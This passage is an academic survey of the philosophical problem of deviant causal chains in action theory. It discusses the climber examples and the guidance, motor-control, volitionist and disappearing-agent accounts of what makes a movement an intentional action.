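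Buckareff distinguishes these cases from one in which a device replaces damaged tissue in Plum's brain and lets him make decisions. The device works as part of Plum, but the neuroscientists pursue a goal of their own. He adds that neuroscientists who had pledged to serve whatever goals Plum has would be like the device. This is hard to reconcile with Bishop's remark about a policy of matching intentions, unless a pledge commits people more firmly than a policy does.

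Plum's case differs from Peacocke's, in which the neurophysiologist steps in after the patient has formed her intention and takes the place of her nerves. Plum's neuroscientists alter how much weight he gives to selfish reasons, and his own reasoning then leads to his intention. Pereboom points out that learning that the home team has lost can also make someone more selfish for a while, and nobody thinks this stops them from making decisions. Buckareff answers that bad news is not aimed at a particular outcome. That difference is real, but it may bear more on whether Plum is responsible for his decision than on whether he makes one. Even if he does not decide to kill White, his intention causes his movements in the normal way, so the killing could still be an intentional action.

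### Guidance

In the cases so far, the trouble often arises after the intention has started the causal chain, when nothing keeps the movement on course. Frankfurt concluded that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person is guiding it while it happens, not on what caused it.

Frankfurt began with purposive behaviour in general. Behaviour is purposive when its course would be adjusted if other forces interfered, and when whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. Processes that nobody guides can meet these conditions. According to Frankfurt, when a person acts, the person guides the behaviour.

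An agent can control a movement without correcting it. Frankfurt described a driver whose car is coasting downhill and who is happy with its speed and direction. The driver does nothing, but the car is moving under his guidance because he is ready to intervene and could do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci calls this a passive form of control. He thinks it lets a theorist define action in terms of control without circularity, because an agent can have control without doing anything.

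The climber has no such control, since he cannot tighten his hand as it gives way. The case is harder if the rope slips slowly enough for him to catch it, and he lets it run because he wants to be rid of his partner. Frankfurt's account implies that he now guides the slipping, even though nervousness started it. This seems right and supports the account, although he is only letting the slipping happen.

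Di Nucci thinks that philosophers should drop the causal theory in favour of guidance. He criticises Mele and Paul Moser's attempt to build guidance into the theory by requiring that the agent follow a plan contained in the intention. He objects that this changes the example of the gunman by giving him a more specific intention, to kill with a bullet in the chest. A new deviant chain can always satisfy the new intention. The bullet might hit the victim's chest as planned, fail to pierce her bulletproof vest, and knock her onto a knife. If the plan rules this out too, someone can invent another accident, until the plan is more detailed than anyone's plans are.

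A perfectly detailed plan would not be enough either. In another of Di Nucci's examples, Ian shoots at Jen and the bullet follows exactly the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero catches it halfway and steers it. Di Nucci says that Ian did not kill Jen. The superhero plays the same role with the bullet as Peacocke's neurophysiologist does with the nerves, and in both cases the agent lacks control.

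Mele had argued that guidance needs mental causes. The driver would not be satisfied with how the car is moving unless he had some desire or intention about it, and we naturally say that he coasts because he wants to. Di Nucci replies that this shows only that the driver may have an intention to coast. Perhaps he intends only to get home, and does not interfere because coasting is getting him there. Di Nucci also cites Carolina Sartorio's work on omissions. She argues that when a bystander fails to jump in to save a drowning child, the cause is that the bystander did not form an intention to jump in, not that he formed an intention not to.

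The intention to get home helps the causal theorist more than Di Nucci allows. The driver is ready to brake if a child runs into the road, or to steer if the car drifts toward a ditch, presumably because he intends to get home safely. If so, a mental state sustains the readiness that makes up his guidance, even if that state is not about coasting. This answer is available to a causal theory that, unlike Davidson's, does not require the reason to be about the action under the description that it explains.

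Di Nucci disagrees with causal theorists less than his advice to abandon their theory suggests. He denies that a movement is an intentional action if and only if it is caused by a mental state with the right content. He does not deny that actions have causes, that causal mechanisms may make up guidance, or that intentions may play some causal role. A theorist who says that an action is a movement that an intention continues to guide has already given up the simplest version of the claim Di Nucci rejects.

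Searle made a proposal of this kind in 1983, when he required the "continuous efficacy" of the intention's content throughout the action. Keil mocks this as an account of the gunman, who cannot make his intention any more effective once the bullet has left the gun. Between the intention and the movement, Keil thinks, the requirement amounts to a demand for immediate causation. But an intention could keep shaping a movement through many intermediate events, as long as the movement kept responding to the intention's content. On this reading, Searle's requirement is the sensitivity condition applied at every stage. It excludes Mele's climber, whose fingers begin to move as he intended, because after the first moment his hand would have slipped whatever he intended.

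### Motor control and attention

Alvin Goldman argued in 1970 that wants and beliefs cause actions in a characteristic way, and that it was unfair to demand that philosophers say what this way is, because that is for neurophysiologists to find out. Keil objects that neurophysiologists would first need to know which chains count as deviant, and that the processes behind these chains might have nothing physical in common. But he grants that physiologists might succeed with chains like the climber's, and recent theorists have tried to say what goes wrong in them.

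In *Experts and Deviants*, Wu argues that causal theorists have neglected attention. A person looking at a scene could usually act on many things, and in many ways. Wu calls the task of linking one target to one response the Many-Many Problem, and argues that people solve it whenever they perform ordinary bodily actions. An intention helps to solve it by making some links more likely than others. Wu compares this to setting the switches in a rail network so that a train from New York goes to Boston. Someone who intends to kick a ball is disposed to select the ball and respond to it by kicking. If they intend to kick a pot instead, they are disposed to select the pot.

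This gives intentions a different causal role than the standard story does. Many intentions last for days, and Wu doubts that acting on an intention always requires an event of activating it. He thinks of an intention as a lasting state that shapes how other processes run.

On Wu's account, an action is controlled with respect to a feature if it has that feature because the agent intended it to, and the intention played the appropriate role. It is automatic with respect to its other features. A novice violinist has to control how she holds the bow and where she puts her finger, while an expert who intends to play middle C does most of this automatically. An action can therefore be automatic in many ways without being an accident. Wu argues that in deviant cases, attention does not link target and response as it should. When Robyn's hand shakes in front of her cat, she may be attending closely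 to the cat because of her intention, but what she sees is not guiding her hand.

One of Wu's premises is that someone who perceptually selects a thing to guide their performance of a task is thereby attending to it. *Movements of Mind. Post 2* treats this as common ground between ordinary people and cognitive scientists, who Wu says already accept it in the way they design experiments. Buehler argues in *Seeing Circles* that cognitive scientists are not committed to it. If Buehler is right, a person may be able to link a target to a response without attending to the target. That would threaten Wu's claim that attention is essential to control, but he could still say that a deviant chain lacks the link between target and response.

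Other theorists start from motor representations, the brain's representations of a movement's goal and of how to carry it out. Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie distinguish three levels of intention. Sam may intend to attend a conference, then intend to walk through the door, while a motor representation controls his steps on a much finer scale. These theorists have to explain how an intention, which has the kind of content that a sentence has, connects with a representation in a different format. Mylopoulos and Pacherie answer that people have concepts of actions they know how to perform, and that these concepts are linked to stored outlines of the movements.

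Joshua Shepherd argues that some intentions have both kinds of content. He cites a 2016 experiment by Day and colleagues, in which people moved a cursor toward a target while the screen misrepresented where their hand was. Before each attempt, they reported where they were aiming. Without meaning to, they learned to compensate for the error, and learned most for movements near where they usually said they were aiming. In *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*, Chen objects that this shows a close connection between intentions and the motor system, not that one state has both kinds of content.

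Chen also argues that no theory of this type excludes deviant chains. In one case, John intends to kneel and propose, but the stress gives him cramps that lower him smoothly onto one knee while his motor representation of kneeling remains normal. In another, Jun's anxiety about his golf makes his muscles tense and relax in exactly the pattern of his usual swing. In a third, Jane intends to raise her hand at a presentation, but a muscle spasm unrelated to her intention raises it. Chen concludes that a correct intention and a correct motor representation do not guarantee an intentional action.

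That is true if the motor representation merely has to be present. But Mylopoulos, Pacherie and Shepherd take motor representations to help produce and control movements, and in John's case the cramps do this instead. Jane's case involves no deviant chain, because her intention does not cause her arm to rise, so even Davidson's simplest theory would exclude it. Jun's case is harder. If his anxiety would have produced a different swing had he intended a different shot, and would have kept adjusting the swing as he went, then it is doing what his nerves normally do, and it is plausible that he swung the club. If it would have produced the same swing whatever he intended, he fails the sensitivity condition.

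Chen recommends going beyond causal theories by adopting Wu's view that intentions bias movements. But biasing is still causal, just as setting the switches on a railway is one of the causes of where the train goes, and Wu presents his account as an addition to the causal theory.

In 2021 Shepherd offered a more general account, which does not depend on how human brains work. For Shepherd, control is a capacity to bring behaviour into line with a plan repeatedly and flexibly, across a suitable range of circumstances. To judge whether a particular success was deviant, we start from the agent's actual circumstances, including how anxious or tired they are, and consider how things could have varied. The success is not deviant if the plan was among its causes, the agent normally does about that well in such circumstances, and the causal route the behaviour took leads to this result often enough.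 The climber fails this test if nervous shaking would sometimes open the hand and sometimes clench it.

But suppose that whenever this climber intends to drop someone, his nerves make his hand shake open. The route then leads to the intended result very often, and he seems to satisfy all three conditions. Di Nucci's point that nervous climbers can be expected to lose their grip makes this case less far-fetched. Shepherd can appeal to flexibility, since a climber with real control could also have let go slowly, or with the other hand. That answer brings back the sensitivity condition and suggests that reliability alone does not distinguish actions from accidents that happen regularly.

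### Does guidance bring the agent back in?

Sensitivity is the most useful of these repairs, provided that it lasts throughout the movement and that the agent can use feedback to correct the movement. It rules out every version of the climber case, and theories of attention and motor control help to explain how people meet this condition. A ban on gaps between intention and movement is either too strict or too weak. Chains that run through other people need a further condition about who else could have chosen the movement, and nobody has yet stated one that everybody accepts.

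Some philosophers think the whole approach is mistaken. *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control* (Baril 2020) argues that event-causal and agent-causal accounts both fail to deal with deviance inside the agent. It proposes that control consists in a disposition to endorse what one is doing, an idea it develops from Frankfurt. *Actions and accidents* (Horst 2020) argues that when people act intentionally, it is no accident that they are doing what they intend, and that the causal theory is, for systematic reasons, badly placed to explain this.

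The sensitivity condition is an attempt to explain what makes a match between intention and movement non-accidental, since a movement that would have changed along with the intention does not match it by luck. But the sensitivity can itself be partly a matter of luck. Peacocke's neurophysiologist decides on a particular occasion to match the patient's intentions and might have decided to do something else, so it is partly an accident that the patient's movement is sensitive to her intention. A causal theorist who adds that the sensitivity must have the right kind of source again relies on an unexplained notion of rightness. This gives some support to Horst's doubt, although the problem is less damaging in ordinary cases, where the connection between people's intentions and their muscles does not depend on what someone else happens to decide.

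Some accounts of guidance assume the agent that the causal theory was supposed to explain. Buckareff, for example, defines an exercise of intentional agency partly in terms of the agent guiding the process until the intention is carried out. Taken at face value, this breaks Bishop's rule against mentioning exercises of control. Buckareff can try to meet the rule by explaining the guiding as the operation of certain causal powers, because he regards an agent as an integrated system of objects and their powers. Frankfurt did not try to meet it, since he was content to say that in action the guidance is ours.

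Guidance in the sense of continuing sensitivity does not break the rule, because a theorist can describe an intention, a movement, a flow of feedback and what would have happened if the intention had been different without mentioning anything that anyone does. But such processes can go on inside a person without being that person's doing, as in anarchic hand syndrome. Causal theorists, like causal volitionists, therefore need to say what would make the guiding state the patient's own. Bishop's final account needs a similar explanation, because it requires feedback to return to the agent's own central processes.

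Bishop's rule allows us to specify whose brain a signal returns to, because we can do so without saying that anyone does anything. But specifying this presupposes a boundary between what belongs to the agent and what does not. The repairs explain how an intention can control a movement. They assume that the intention is the agent's own, and that when it controls the movement, the agent does.

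## Does a volition rule out deviant causal chains?

Volitionists say that the climber who loses his grip never willed to let go. If every bodily action begins with an act of will, then a movement that comes only from nerves is not an action, however well it suits the person's wishes. McCann (1998) defends this answer, and Duncan retells his example, which puts John Wilkes Booth in a similar position. Just as Booth gets Lincoln in his sights, his own desire to shoot shocks him. His muscles clench, including those in his trigger finger, and the gun goes off. McCann argues that a proper volitional account excludes such cases without also excluding genuine actions, which causal theorists have not managed to do.

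Applied to Davidson's climber, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A person performs a bodily action only if the person's own volition produces the movement.
2. A volition is an act of willing. Wanting to be rid of someone, believing that letting go would achieve this, and feeling horror at the thought are not acts of willing.
3. The climber's want and belief unnerved him, and his nervousness opened his hand. At no point did he will his hand to open.
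4. Therefore his letting go was not an action.

The argument reaches the correct conclusion without any clause about causing "in the right way", but its third premise needs some support. A volitionist argues in a circle if the only evidence that the climber did not will to let go is that he did not act.

Magill's *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy* offers some independent support. When the climber's hand slips, he knows immediately that he is not letting go on purpose. He cannot infer this from the relation between his wish and the movement, because the wish caused the movement and the movement fulfils it. He cannot infer it from his nervousness either, because nervousness can be part of the cause of a real action, as Adam Morton pointed out. Magill concludes that actions must have some further feature that the slipping lacks. A volition could be that feature, although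 Magill prefers a different candidate.

The argument treats a volition only as necessary for action. To solve the problem of deviant chains, a volitionist also needs a sufficient condition. The obvious proposal is that a movement is an action whenever the agent wills it and the willing causes it. On this view, a complete action runs from reasons to an intention, a volition, a movement and then an outcome. The climber's nerves bypassed the volition, but they could have interfered at any other point in the chain.

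### A volition that misfires

Suppose the climber decides to let go and wills his hand to open. The signal to his muscles fails, but he wills so hard that the strain makes his fingers jerk apart, and the rope runs out. He willed his hand to open, and his willing caused it to open, but he didn't open it, any more than the nervous climber did.

*Action and volition*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, holds that actions are causings that include both a volition and its effects. It argues that this theory handles wayward causes, which the causal theory fails to do. But the straining climber's volition caused the effect it was aimed at. Unless some causings do not count as actions, the theory implies that he opened his hand.

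Ginet thinks that the content of a volition refers to the volition itself as the cause of the exertion, but this does not exclude the case. The straining climber's volition meets this condition if his fingers jerk apart with roughly the force he willed. Ginet allows that people never will a perfectly precise force or direction, which makes an accidental match easier.

Audi has a separate objection to contents that refer to themselves, aimed at John Searle's theory of intention. Young children can intend to raise a hand before they have the concept of an intention, so their intention cannot be that the hand should rise because of that intention. The objection seems to apply equally to a volition whose content mentions willing. Audi suspects that adults who think they find such contents in their minds add them later. If a machine responded to a listener's wish to ask a question by raising her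 arm faster than usual, she might say that she had intended it to rise in the normal way. Perhaps she would only be reporting what she would have intended if she had thought about it.

According to Keil, Ginet relies not only on a volition's content but also on a reliable mechanism that ensures a sufficient match between what someone wills and what the body does. Strain is not such a mechanism, so Ginet can say that the climber did not open his hand. But this is a condition on how the volition causes the movement, so Ginet needs an "in the right way" clause between volition and movement, just as the causal theorist needed one between intention and movement.

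It is not obvious how reliable the mechanism has to be. Magill quotes an example of Peacocke's in which a substance in someone's brain stops nerve signals from getting scrambled. Without it, the person's body would move, but not as intended. The substance is there by luck, yet while it lasts the person can act intentionally. So Ginet should require only that, on this occasion, a different volition would have produced a correspondingly different movement, even if the connection would not hold on other days. This is the sensitivity condition with "volition" in place of "intention".

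In *Voluntary Exertion of the Body* (2012), a chapter of his book *On Action*, Ginet imagines a person whose brain is wired to a door so that she can open it by saying "Open sesame!" in her head, without exerting her body. She does open the door, though by a far stranger route than the straining climber's, so strangeness is not what disqualifies him. She can presumably count on the wiring, whereas he was not counting on the strain. If he had known that straining loosens his grip, and had strained for that purpose, he would have let go of the rope intentionally by an unusual method.

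Ginet's comparison of willing to steering helps him a little more in ruling out deviant chains. During a slow movement, the person wills a slightly different exertion at each moment, and an accidental effect of strain is unlikely to match these changes. But a match is still possible, and the comparison helps less when a hand springs open in an instant.

Moore makes a simpler proposal, quoted by Audi, that volitions must "directly (or proximately)" cause movements. He thinks he is entitled to this notion because lawyers need some idea of proximate cause whenever they talk about causation. But lawyers mostly use the idea to decide which results of an act a person should answer for, while the puzzle about the climber is whether he acted. Audi objects that, for all we know, other events normally come between a volition and a movement. Some of them might even be mental, such as monitoring a difficult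 movement. Brand's ban on causal gaps between an intention and the body's response had much the same difficulty.

### Did the climber act by willing?

Volitionists can reply that the straining climber did act, because he willed his hand to open and willing is an act. The causal chain went wrong only afterwards. If so, his case is a kind of consequential deviance, like that of the gunman and the pigs, rather than basic deviance, in which no action occurs. His willing deviantly caused his hand to open, just as the gunman's shot deviantly caused the victim's death. Basic deviance then occurs only where there is no volition, and volitionists already have an answer to those cases.

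This reply fits our judgement of the straining climber. The nervous climber had a shameful wish, but the straining climber tried to kill his partner and could hardly excuse himself by pointing out that his hand had opened in an unexpected way. The reply also fits McCann's interpretation of people with paralysis, because if they have done something by willing in vain, so has the climber.

The reply does not explain when someone has opened a hand. The straining climber and a climber who lets go in the normal way have both willed, and both hands open as a result, but only the second climber has opened his hand. Calling the movement a consequence of an earlier act does not explain the difference. It raises a new version of the question about the gunman, who also acted and got the result he wanted. Ginet still needs his reliable mechanism to determine which of a volition's effects are things the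 agent does.

Whether the reply makes the problem easier depends on which kind of deviance is harder to deal with. Davidson thought the problem of internal chains could not be solved, but was only unsure about external ones, so he might have welcomed the reclassification. Keil thinks consequential deviance is harder, since there may be nothing wrong with the agent's nerves or muscles. But something is wrong with the straining climber's nerves, and a physiologist might find the failed signal, so reclassifying his case leaves it as open to a scientific answer as before.

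Some volitionists cannot give this reply. *Action and volition* allows that willing may amount to trying in every action, but denies that it is ever an action in its own right. Moore does not accept that the basic action is itself a volition either. For these theorists, the straining climber did not act before his hand opened, so his case is still one of basic deviance.

Causal theorists can accept much of what makes the reply attractive. In *Volition*, Ginet describes the view of Frederick Adams and Alfred Mele that intention, trying and feedback together fill the main roles that philosophers have given to volitions. On their view, trying to do something is an event with that goal, which an intention starts and normally sustains. A successful trying is the action itself rather than its cause. Adams and Mele could therefore say that the straining climber tried to open his hand and failed,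 and that his hand then opened by accident.

The reply does help non-causal volitionists in one way. If willing is by its nature an act, it does not need the right kind of cause to be one, and nothing else counts as willing just because it has suitable causes. Causal theorists cannot say the same, because on their view whether any event is an action depends on how it came about.

### A will that works unnoticed

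The straining climber's trouble comes from an effort he can feel. Magill thinks awareness also causes the original climber's trouble. The climber becomes aware of what he is thinking of doing, this unnerves him, and his nervousness loosens his grip, so his wish acts on his hand only indirectly. The man who spills his drink at the party goes through the same steps.

Magill infers that the right kind of cause must be unable to make the agent think about the coming action. Beliefs, desires and intentions do not qualify, since people can be aware of them. A special intention that caused movement too quickly for thought might qualify, but Magill finds this proposal badly motivated. Philosophers wanted intentions to cause actions because they saw intentions as a kind of reason, and a state that leaves no time to reconsider cannot count in favor of one course over another.

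Magill proposes instead that the cause is a mechanism, which he calls the Will. A person's intentions, preferences and judgements trigger it, and it makes the body behave accordingly. Training and habit affect its responses, so it may respond more readily to a weak desire than to a strong one. When people make a fist, they are aware of making a fist, but not of anything that causes their fingers to close. To explain how they still know what they are doing, Magill appeals to an action schema, a pattern that the mechanism selects and that directs the muscles. People are aware of the schema and of the match between it and the feedback from their muscles, and this awareness gives them a sense of being in control.

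Ginet's volition, by contrast, is a conscious part of the experience of moving. Other volitionists are closer to Magill. Ginet notes that Larry Davis used "volition" for a subconscious process that a theorist posits to explain both the body's exertion and the agent's belief that he is acting. A volition of Davis's kind could not frighten the climber, but he could notice one of Ginet's kind with horror as he willed.

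But events can have side effects that nobody is aware of. Suppose the mechanism in the climber's brain triggers a surge of adrenaline as it sends its signal. The signal fails, but the adrenaline opens his hand. This is an accident, even though no thought has unnerved him. Magill accepts that the agent's unawareness of the mechanism rules out only cases like Davidson's and Frankfurt's. For failures later in the chain, he also requires that the movement be suitably sensitive to the mechanism, and he expects the match between schema and feedback to help ensure this.

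Magill recognises that a hidden will might be redundant if some version of the sensitivity condition excludes every deviant chain. He answers that sensitivity to earlier attitudes is the wrong thing to look for, because people can act intentionally without any relevant earlier attitude. In his example, you feel a cramp coming on in your knee and decide to do some step-ups on the bottom stair. On the way, you become absorbed in another problem, and you are halfway up the stairs before you notice. You had neither an intention nor a reason to climb the stairs, but your legs did not move as they would in a spasm. Magill says that you climbed intentionally, because an action schema coordinated your steps.

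This is a problem for Davidson's early theory, in which every intentional action has a primary reason. It is less of a problem for causal theorists who accept that habit can produce an intention without a reason. They could say that such an intention guided your steps. Their disagreement with Magill would then largely be about whether an action schema is a kind of intention.

Magill also uses his distinction between earlier intentions and intention in acting to solve a puzzle from Peacocke. On Monday, a servant decides to break his master's vase on Wednesday, knowing that he will be nervous when he picks it up and that his nervousness will make him drop it. He then forgets how the plan is supposed to work. On Wednesday he picks up the vase, intending to break it in the ordinary way, and drops it out of nervousness. Peacocke thought that the letting go was intentional with respect to Monday's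 intention but not with respect to Wednesday's. Magill argues that the servant picked up the vase intentionally, but that letting go was not an intentional action at all. The servant intended on Monday that his grip would loosen, but people can intend an event that is not an action if they can bring it about by acting. A volitionist can agree, since the servant willed picking up the vase but not dropping it.

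### Volitions that arise in the wrong way

A chain can also go wrong before the volition. Suppose the climber intends to let go, his intention throws him into a panic, and in his panic he wills his hand to open. The signals reach his muscles and his fingers open just as he wills. This climber did let go. People often run away or shout for help in a panic, and we do not regard this as a mere accident.

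It is less clear that the climber let go for his reason. He wanted to be free of the weight and danger, and this desire caused the willing through his intention and his panic. But the right explanation of why he let go may be that he panicked. This revives Davidson's challenge, and Davidson's own answer does not meet it here, because the reason caused the action but may still not be the reason for which the climber acted.

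A causal volitionist therefore needs another "in the right way" clause between intention and volition, and one between wish and intention, since a wish could panic someone into forming an intention. Audi objects to Moore that a volition might itself have a deviant cause, and says it is then not clear that the resulting behaviour has any claim to be action. That seems too severe for the panicking climber, because his volition is enough to establish that he acted, though it doesn't settle why.

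Non-causal volitionists face the same challenge but cannot use Davidson's answer. Duncan reports that McCann applies his non-causal view to every step from Booth's desire to his decision, intention and willing. But the panicking climber and one who coolly lets go to save himself have desires, intentions and volitions with the same contents, so content alone cannot tell us that only the second acted for the sake of his safety. McCann could say that the panicking climber did not carry out his intention, but he would then have to explain what carrying out an intention involves beyond willing what one intended.

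A volitionist could say that willing for a reason also requires the agent to intend, while willing, that this very act serve a certain end, and that someone in a panic has no such intention. But he might have one. He could think, as he wills, that letting go will save him, yet be so panicked that he would have willed the same thing without that thought. It is hard to say what is wrong with this intention except that it did not move him, which is Davidson's point.

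### Volitions that another person induces

In the next case, a neuroscientist detects the climber's intention, worries that the climber won't act on it, and stimulates his brain so that he wills his hand to open. The climber's own volition then opens his hand in the normal way. Peacocke's neurophysiologist took the place of a patient's nerves, but this neuroscientist leaves the climber's nerves alone.

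The causal volitionist's verdict depends on which causal role defines a volition. If the role is just to set the body moving, the neuroscientist has induced a volition and the climber's letting go is an action. But Moore also describes volitions as executing the agent's more general intentions and the desires and beliefs behind them. On this fuller definition, we can't call the event in the climber's brain a volition until we decide whether it executes his intention even though the neuroscientist produced it. Causal theorists faced the same difficulty over chains that run through another person, and appealing to volitions does not resolve it.

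Ginet's theory implies more simply that the climber let go, because what makes a volition an action is intrinsic to it, so its origin is irrelevant. We may blame the neuroscientist more than the climber, but this does not show that the climber did nothing. McCann could add that the climber did not act freely, because on McCann's libertarian view, forming or carrying out an intention is free only if earlier causes do not determine it.

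This verdict is harder to accept if the climber is devoted to his partner and has no wish to let go. He is holding on with all his strength when the neuroscientist presses a button. He suddenly wills his hand to open, and his partner falls. If the intrinsic character of the willing is enough to make it his act, then he has dropped his partner. Many people would say that the neuroscientist did this and the climber was only the instrument.

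A volitionist could avoid this result by insisting that real volitions have no causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that some philosophers explain an agent's power to initiate action by appealing to uncaused acts of the will. The neuroscientist would then not have produced a real volition, though the event might feel exactly like one. To accept this solution, Ginet would have to give up his view that an event is an action if it has a certain felt quality. A volitionist who accepts it makes the status of an act depend on its history, as causal theorists do, even if the required history is an absence of causes.

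Magill suggests a verdict between acting and not acting. If the neuroscientist makes the climber's will respond to a desire that would otherwise have had no effect on it, given his training and habits, then his letting go is disconnected from his past choices and his character. But the usual mechanism still produces it, and it may feel to him like acting, so it is unlike a spasm. Magill calls it "quasi-acting". This describes the devoted climber well if he has some faint, resisted desire to save himself, but not otherwise, since the mechanism is supposed to respond to the agent's attitudes.

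If the neuroscientist reproduces what the climber's will would have done anyway, the climber's letting go still reflects his character. Magill nevertheless counts such cases as deviant, because he accepts Peacocke's rule that the chain must not run through another person's intentions. He defends the rule against Bishop's example of an assistant who holds together the wires connecting a patient's nerves. The patient's movement depends on the assistant's intention, but the signal passes through the wires, not through that intention. Similarly, if someone could block the climber's will with a switch but leaves it alone, the climber's movements are no less his own. This distinction improves on Peacocke's bare rule because it explains why some dependence on other people is harmless.

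Magill also finds a gap in Bishop's alternative condition, that any feedback must return to the agent. A blink is over too quickly for feedback to guide it, so if a neurophysiologist detected someone's intention to blink and triggered the blink, Bishop's condition would not rule the case out.

### Outcomes and side effects

A volition does not rule out chains that go wrong after the movement. The gunman in the case of the pigs willed to pull the trigger, and his finger moved as he willed. Or suppose a climber who wants his partner dead calmly wills his hand to open, and it does. The rope snags on a spike of rock and holds his partner, but the jolt dislodges a boulder, which kills the partner. The climber opened his hand intentionally, but he did not bring about the death intentionally. On Ginet's theory, the volition could not help to explain this, because it concerns only the force that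 the body exerts at that moment.

Some theorists give the act that begins an action a broader content. Ginet notes that Jennifer Hornsby's tryings, which play much the same role as his volitions, can be directed at external results such as opening a door. But if the climber was trying to kill his partner, the death caused by the boulder was the result he was trying for. To exclude this case, his trying would have to specify how the death should come about, and Keil's objection that plans are never detailed enough applies to tryings as much as to intentions.

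People also bring about results that they expect but do not aim at. In *Deviant Formal Causation*, Paul (2011) uses such results to argue that non-causal theories can have their own deviance problem. Her target is a group of theories that draw on Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention*, not volitionism. According to these theories, people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why, without having to observe themselves. Paul interprets this practical knowledge as a formal cause, Aristotle's term for what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. Davidson's causes are efficient causes, which bring things about.

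The theory seems to deal with ordinary deviant chains. In an example Paul takes from Mele, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass of water to distract his commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass over. The commentator loses her place, but the philosopher does not know that he is distracting her by means of this movement, so on this theory he does not perform an action of distracting her.

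Paul then adapts an example from Anscombe. Two gardeners are pumping water into the tank that supplies a house, and both know that the water is poisoned and that the people inside, a gang of evil politicians, will drink it. The murderous gardener wants them dead so that a rival group can take power. The indifferent gardener just wants to earn his pay. They make the same movements and have the same knowledge of what they are doing. If such knowledge determines which action a person performs, both are intentionally poisoning the household. But only the murderous gardener aims to poison anyone, while the indifferent gardener foresees the poisoning as a side effect. Paul calls this deviant formal causation, because what the indifferent gardener does fits his practical knowledge but does not count as what he intended.

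Anscombe would have distinguished the gardeners by their answers when asked why they are poisoning the household. The murderous gardener gives a reason, and the indifferent one says he didn't care about that. Paul replies that something must make these answers true, since people often disown things they fully intended. Perhaps they are true because only the murderous gardener treated the poisoning as a step toward his goal. But both men knew about the poison when they decided what to do, and both judged they had enough reason to go ahead. The indifferent gardener could truthfully say he is poisoning the household to earn his pay, because this is the only water there is. So a theory that begins with practical knowledge has to explain why the poison counts as a step in one man's reasoning and not in the other's. Paul doubts it can do so without assuming the distinction between intending and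 foreseeing. Her opponents could hold that people intend everything they foresee, but that would abolish the distinction.

Causal theorists can distinguish the two gardeners more easily, because they regard an intention as more than knowledge of what one is doing. As Paul explains, they take it to be a state that tends to start an action and guide it to completion. If the poison ran out, the murderous gardener would presumably look for more, while the indifferent gardener would carry on pumping.

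Ginet and McCann can avoid Paul's objection as it stands, since neither identifies intention with knowledge. McCann even holds that Booth could have intended to shoot Lincoln while believing that Lincoln's security made it impossible. But volitions as they conceive them do not distinguish the gardeners either. Both men will the same exertions of the arm, and the content of neither volition includes poison. The difference has to come from the gardeners' intentions, and a non-causal volitionist cannot explain it by saying that one man's intention causes him to keep his pumping directed at the poisoning. Baril complains more generally that recent non-causal theories appear to lack an account of what it is for agents to control their behaviour. Ginet provides part of this account by explaining how volitions control the body, but he still needs to explain how intentions control volitions.

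The table lists the cases in the order in which the chain goes wrong, after the original climber, who has no volition.

| Where the chain goes wrong | What happens to the climber | Does he let go? | What a volitionist has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volition missing | Nerves open his hand | No | Nothing |
| Intention to volition | Panic makes him will | Yes, but perhaps not for his reason | How an intention must lead to a volition |
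| Intention to volition, through another person | A neuroscientist makes him will | Ginet: yes. Causal volitionists: it depends on how they define a volition | Whether a volition's origin matters |
| Volition to movement | The signal fails and strain opens his hand | No, though he may have acted by willing | A reliable or sensitive link |
| Movement to outcome | He lets go, but a boulder kills his partner | Yes, but he does not kill intentionally | An account of intended outcomes |

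## What does it mean to say that the agent disappears?

Suppose that a causal theorist found a condition that excluded every deviant chain. An action would then be a movement that the agent's desire, belief and intention caused in the right way. Some philosophers would still object that this account describes states causing events but never a person doing anything. Himmelreich's *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem* traces the objection's name, "the disappearing agent", to David Velleman's *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), but the objection itself is older.

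Philosophers who raise the objection do not all have the same complaint. On the activity reading, nobody in the standard story does anything, because the story contains only happenings. On the ownership reading, which is Velleman's, people in the standard story can act from motives that they do not accept as theirs, and so fail to take part fully in what they do. On the experience reading, the story conflicts with what acting feels like. A reply to one of these complaints may leave the others unanswered. In debates about free will, the same name also covers the worry that when earlier events leave a decision open, nothing in an event-causal theory allows the agent to settle it. This worry arises only for people who think that free decisions are undetermined.

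### Velleman's argument

In a passage that Baril quotes, Velleman describes a long-planned meeting with an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand comments provoke him, his replies grow louder and sharper, and they part in anger. Velleman later realises that his grievances had built up in the weeks before the meeting and hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution gave his remarks their hurtful edge.

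The standard story fits the quarrel. Velleman's motive for breaking with his friend led to an intention, which shaped what he said. But he had never decided to end the friendship, and he did not realise at the time that he was ending it. *Agency and Alienation*, a critique by the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby, gives an example of what people say after such episodes: it was my resentment speaking, not I.

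Velleman was building on Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who craves a drug but also wants the craving not to move him. Frankfurt called this kind of wish a second-order volition, although it is a desire about one's desires and not an act of will. The addict takes the drug anyway. In Frankfurt's view he identifies with his wish to resist, so he is like a bystander to the craving that moves him.

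Velleman thought that such cases expose a gap in the standard story. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baril and *Agency and Alienation* present it, runs roughly as follows:

1. When someone acts in the full sense, the agent does two things. He forms an intention under the influence of his reasons, and he produces the behaviour that carries it out.
2. In the standard story, desires and beliefs cause the intention, and the intention causes the behaviour.
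3. An agent can disown any of these states, as the addict disowns his craving.
4. When he disowns them, they may still cause the behaviour just as the story requires, but he does not take part in it in the full sense.
5. Therefore the workings of these states cannot be what his taking part consists in.

Velleman concluded that the standard story describes, at best, defective action, in which people act unwittingly or half-heartedly. He granted that every agent, including the addict, participates in his actions in the sense that he does them, but he found "human action par excellence" missing from the story.

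Agent causation would bring the agent back, but Velleman rejected it. He wanted an explanation in terms of only states and events, so he looked for a mental state that plays the agent's role and that the agent cannot disown. Weighing one's reasons cannot play that role, although it comes at the right point, between the reasons and the intention, because it is itself something an agent does. As Mele points out, if the agent's part in an action were a further action, that action would also need an agent, and the explanation would never end. Velleman therefore chose the motive that drives the weighing, which is a desire to act in accordance with reasons.

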